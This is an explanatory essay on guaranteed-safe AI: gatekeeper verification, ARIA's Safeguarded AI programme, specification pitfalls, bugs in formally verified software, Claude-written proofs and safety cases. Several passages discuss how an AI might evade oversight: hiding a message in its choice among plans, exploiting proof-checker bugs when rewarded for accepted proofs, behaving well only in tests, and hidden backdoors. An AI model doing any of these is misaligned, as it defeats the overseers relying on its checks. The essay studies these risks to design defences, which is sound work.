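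Such a system could act as a guardrail for other AIs. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has a formal safety case (a structured argument for safety) for an AI that would watch other models and block their dangerous actions. Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had given it computing resources, which it needs to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. A guardrail without goals removes one source of danger, but it can still approve a harmful action if its theories leave out the cause of the harm.

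### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported in April that nine British teams would develop methods for such guarantees.

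That November, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled a competition to train specialised AI for the programme. General AI models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the competition's £18 million to software tools that help AI agents write models and proofs.

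ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the physical demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots while companies might still have kept the riskiest AI from the public. ARIA considers that hope refuted. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The existing physical projects can run to their scheduled end.

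Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to attacks. It will end in late 2027.

The move takes the programme to the area where premise 1 is easiest to satisfy, though ARIA doesn't present it as a retreat from world models. To prove a program secure, engineers need a model of the computer and of what an attacker can do, but not of the weather or the human body. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had already shown that this can work. According to Ammann, its formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

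For physical systems, the evidence is much thinner. ARIA's page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works. The team is now developing tools with industrial partners, but the page reports no measured effect on safety or cost. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theoretical projects that aim to define languages for world models and specifications. These languages are meant to let people soundly over-approximate a wide range of real situations. They could make it easier to write down what a model leaves open, but people will still have to notice which causes are missing from the model.

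Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices as they improve. According to the thesis, as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The thesis also suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, where causes are uncertain. Consistency is easier to achieve, but a consistent epidemic model can still predict the wrong number of deaths.

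## Guaranteed-safe AI: the specification, the proof and the running system

A perfect world model doesn't make an AI safe if the specification permits something terrible. Suppose the AI in the town with the power station can also disconnect customers, and the specification requires only that the power line carry at most 100 MW. On a hot evening, the AI proposes to cut off the hospital, which would reduce the load to 97 MW. The verifier approves the plan because it keeps the load within the limit.

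### Easy specifications and hard ones

Engineers can state some safety rules exactly, such as that a program must never write outside its own memory or that a drone must never enter a certain region. Each of these rules is a condition on quantities the world model already contains.

An exact specification can still leave out an obvious requirement. A natural rule for a program that sorts numbers is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this rule. Programmers can fix the specification by also requiring the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input. Together, the two rules define sorting completely.

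Most software has no definition as short as that. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs in which a program breaks the implicit rules about how it should work. An online shop that pays the same refund twice has such a bug. The program doesn't crash, so automated tools rarely detect the error, and a verifier won't detect it unless someone has written the rule down.

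Rules about harm to people are much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. This requires a detailed model of the readers and a definition of harm, and people disagree about which borderline cases count as harmful. The designers could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

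Designers often fall back on a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with what they care about. The town might count the customers without power, which is a fair guide to the harm when storms cause the outages. But an AI that has to keep the count low will cut off the hospital, which is one customer, before a street of fifty houses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

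The better an AI is at searching for plans, the more accurate the specification has to be. Suppose a specification wrongly accepts one in 1,000 harmful plans. If the AI happens to propose one harmful plan, the chance of approval is 0.1%. If harmful plans tend to be cheaper and the AI tries 5,000 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

assuming that the mistakes are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure a little by requiring that an AI can satisfy a specification completely. An AI can finish the job of keeping the load under 100 MW, but it could go on minimising the load forever.

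### Narrow, conservative and learned specifications

One answer to these problems is to specify only what the whole system must avoid. Engineers can require that a self-driving car doesn't hit anyone, even though they can't write a complete specification for its vision network, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of the pixels in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" of ranked rules for self-driving cars, with a smaller core set for the backup system.

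This shortens the specification partly by expanding the world model, which now has to describe pedestrians and how the sensors perceive them. A narrow rule also doesn't cover other harms. A car that never hits anyone could still block an ambulance. Supporters accept this and hope to build many narrow systems that each do something useful. Critics complain that supporters talk about closed, well-understood tasks when they argue that proofs are feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that the world needs proofs. I think the complaint is fair against anyone who makes both arguments at once, though it is not an objection to the narrow systems themselves.

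A conservative specification forbids more than safety requires. An extreme version requires the AI to have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. An AI that met this requirement would probably be harmless, but it couldn't run a power station. The designers would have to add exceptions, and for each one they would face the original question of what is safe.

Milder versions can work. A DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list. That rule is easy to state and check, although experts still have to decide what goes on the list. Some supporters worry that a very capable AI could hide a message in its choice among acceptable plans. With 1,024 plans, the choice can carry ten bits of information. They suggest demanding a proof that only one solution exists, so that the AI can only give the answer or withhold it. The town could get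 a unique solution by asking for the cheapest plan and adding a rule for ties. But the AI would then have to prove that no cheaper plan exists, which can be far harder than proving that a plan is safe.

The most ambitious answer is to learn the specification from people's behaviour. Suppose that in the town's records, every long outage also affected many customers, and the operators worked hard to avoid such outages. They may have cared about the length, the number of customers, or both, and more records with the same pattern can't show which. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most sources of data have this problem, even when the data is unlimited.

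A cautious program could keep every interpretation that fits the records and approve only plans acceptable under all of them. This protects the town whether length or numbers matter, but it blocks more plans. It doesn't protect a patient on a home ventilator if none of the interpretations includes medical equipment.

The program also has to assume how choices reflect preferences. If the operators delayed repairs because they were short of staff, a program that treats every delay as a free choice will infer that they didn't mind outages. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI treats the human's goal as unknown and so has a reason to ask about it, depends on similar assumptions.

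AI could help people write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Someone who sees that one draft permits cutting off the hospital and the other doesn't can easily choose between them. The researchers also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. But if that statement is wrong, a developer who offered a guarantee loses more than one who claimed only that the system did well in tests.

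### What testers found in verified software

Even with a good specification, the guarantee fails if the proof is wrong or describes a different system from the one that runs. The best evidence about these failures comes from ordinary software, where engineers have been writing machine-checked proofs for decades.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that must stay consistent with each other even when messages go astray. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it:

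| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected a whole request to arrive at once, and crashed when only part of it did |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, IronFleet's tools could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |

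The proof of the Chapar algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.

The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing kit focused on them detected 13 of the 16 bugs. However, the sample was only three research prototypes, and the researchers didn't look for bugs in the operating system or hardware.

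Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, offer a more direct comparison. In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr generated random C programs and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. They found hundreds of previously unknown bugs in ordinary compilers. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover. They found no wrong translations in its latest version after about six years of processor time. This is about the best experimental evidence that proofs make software more reliable, because the same tests exposed many errors in the other compilers.

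The operating-system kernel seL4 is an example of how much work such reliability used to take. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. When seL4's developers published the proof in 2009, they stated that they assumed the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct on those processors.

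Assumptions about the hardware are harder to remove. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have hacked some verified systems through the physical properties of their chips. In a RowHammer attack, for instance, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable hardware, which would have to reveal any failure or tampering.

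None of these tests involved harm to users, but a 2026 dispute includes a failure in use. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that uses machine-checked proofs. Nine were in code without proofs. One of those nine was a mix-up in the byte order that different versions of the code use to store numbers, and it caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal.

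Cryspen answered in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The company also said that not all of the library is verified and listed tools that users have to trust. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, disputes the first claim. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) counts 16 vulnerabilities in six projects and includes wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms among the causes. Whichever company is right, the Signal failure came from outside the verified code, and Signal's users had no way of knowing what the proofs covered.

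### AI-written proofs and their limits

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which Anthropic worked on with the company Theorem. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data and check for crashes. They turned each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

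Testing can't check every possible input. An input of just eight bytes can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and a computer that tried a million of them per second would need almost 600,000 years to try them all.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope. The work took a few weeks and has these limits:

- The theorems cover 239 test programs, so they don't cover every way of using the libraries.
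- Each program is self-contained, does one thing at a time and runs on a RISC-V processor, a type that few ordinary computers use.
- The proofs rely on a model of the processor and of Linux, and on a fixed amount of memory.
- Claude patched some bugs along the way, so some proofs apply to the repaired code.

A program can also satisfy the theorem and still give wrong answers. A library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, and it would pass unless one of the test's assertions checked the output. The researchers went beyond this theorem in one case. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to its published standard. This proof was possible because the standard already existed.

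OpenNET also reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read proofs that long, so people have to trust the checker.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this a strength. Kleppmann argues that an AI's mistakes don't matter because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is small and verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it.

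In July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both the proof assistant Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. Three days later, a researcher traced Lean's acceptance to a bug in its kernel, the part that checks every proof. According to the release note from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, including a false one. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but a proof could exploit an unrelated bug in Nanoda at the same time.

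Lean's developers fixed the kernel the same day. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a bug like this, but such bugs matter more for AI-written proofs, because training that rewards an AI whenever the checker accepts its work also rewards it for finding bugs in the checker. More independent checkers would make these bugs harder to exploit, though two weren't enough in this case.

The file-compression program that an AI agent attacked in an earlier experiment shows a different gap. One of its main theorems, which kirancodes.me quotes, guarantees that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers only files made by the program's own compressor, but an attacker can send the program any file. The post's conclusion, as quoted by jmason.ie (2026), attributes the crash that the agent found to a missing specification. Lean (2026) fixed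 the runtime's memory error in version 4.28.1.

### What cheaper proofs change

When proofs take less work, engineers can prove properties that weren't worth 20 person-years before. They can also prove properties of the finished machine code instead of the source code, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

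How much this helps depends on where the doubt lies. Here are some invented figures for two systems, a library that reads files and the "climate agent" that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine:

| Doubt about | File-reading library | Climate agent |
|---|---|---|
| The world model | 0.5% | 20% |
| The specification | 0.5% | 20% |
| The proof | 3% | 3% |
| The match with the running system | 1% | 1% |
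| Total, at most | 5% | 44% |
| Total if the proof is certainly right | 2% | 41% |

A perfect proof removes more than half of the doubt about the library and hardly any of the doubt about the climate agent.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work in verification, describe the same shift in *The proof is in the spec*. They cite an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise some software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to establish that the code is correct. Like Ammann, they expect specifications and assumptions to become the hard part as proofs become easier to produce.

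Kleppmann's point about mistakes therefore applies to proofs but not to specifications. A checker rejects invalid proofs, but it accepts a valid proof of a useless theorem. For example, every program satisfies a theorem about inputs that are both empty and longer than one byte, because no such inputs exist. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, a person has to make sure the theorem is worth proving. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

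A careful reader can work out what a particular claim means, as the Ethereum Foundation did for SP1, a project whose proofs are in Lean. The foundation's audit lists every axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) and separates standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel, from unusual ones, such as the correctness of certain lookup tables.

### Proofs and safety cases

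Dalrymple and colleagues give three further reasons not to rely on tests alone. Someone could plant a backdoor that cryptography makes hard to detect. The AI could recognise the test environment and behave well only there. And people may change their behaviour, for example by driving more aggressively once they are used to self-driving cars.

A gatekeeper that checks every plan is useful against an AI that behaves well only in tests, because it doesn't matter when the AI starts to misbehave. But such an AI would also look for harmful plans that the specification accepts, so the protection depends on the quality of the specification and the world model.

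The argument shows that tests need a supplement. It doesn't show that the supplement has to be a proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't quite say so either. They ask for a "positive safety case" with quantified guarantees, which can rest on empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both. A safety case breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the power station, part of it might look like this:

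| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, approved plans keep the load within 100 MW | Machine-checked proof | A bug in the checker |
| Demand stays between 80 and 110 MW | Ten years of records | A heatwave |
| The line can carry 100 MW | Inspections and a temperature sensor | Hot weather |
| An overload is the only serious harm the AI can cause | Review by engineers and the hospital | Permission to disconnect customers |
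| Only approved commands reach the station | Code inspection and attempted break-ins | A forgotten maintenance connection |

The proof is the evidence for one row of the table. It is probably the strongest evidence there, and the engineers couldn't replace it with tests if there were very many possible plans. The other rows contain the proof's assumptions, which need other kinds of evidence. In this sense the two approaches don't compete, because without such a table the users of a guarantee have to guess what it depends on.

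The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they can assign a high probability to a claim they have hardly examined. A proof can at least reduce the number of doubts that accumulate, because it combines thousands of small claims about the code into one that a machine has checked.

Backup systems reduce the risk of total failure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safety mechanisms each fail with probability 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². If the proved controller and a separate circuit breaker each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the combined risk is 0.01%. But if there is a 0.5% chance of a heatwave that disables both in the same year, the combined risk is at least 0.5%, which is fifty times as high. The engineers would have to list the heatwave in the safety case, because neither mechanism's own proof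 would cover it.

The approaches compete for funding and over what regulators should demand. Requiring a sound proof for every dangerous system would in effect ban those for which nobody can write a specification, probably including general-purpose chatbots. Accepting any well-argued safety case would allow some of these systems based on tests and monitoring. Dalrymple and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on developers once a system's capabilities or risks pass some threshold. A regulator who agrees still has to decide how much doubt to tolerate where no proof is possible.
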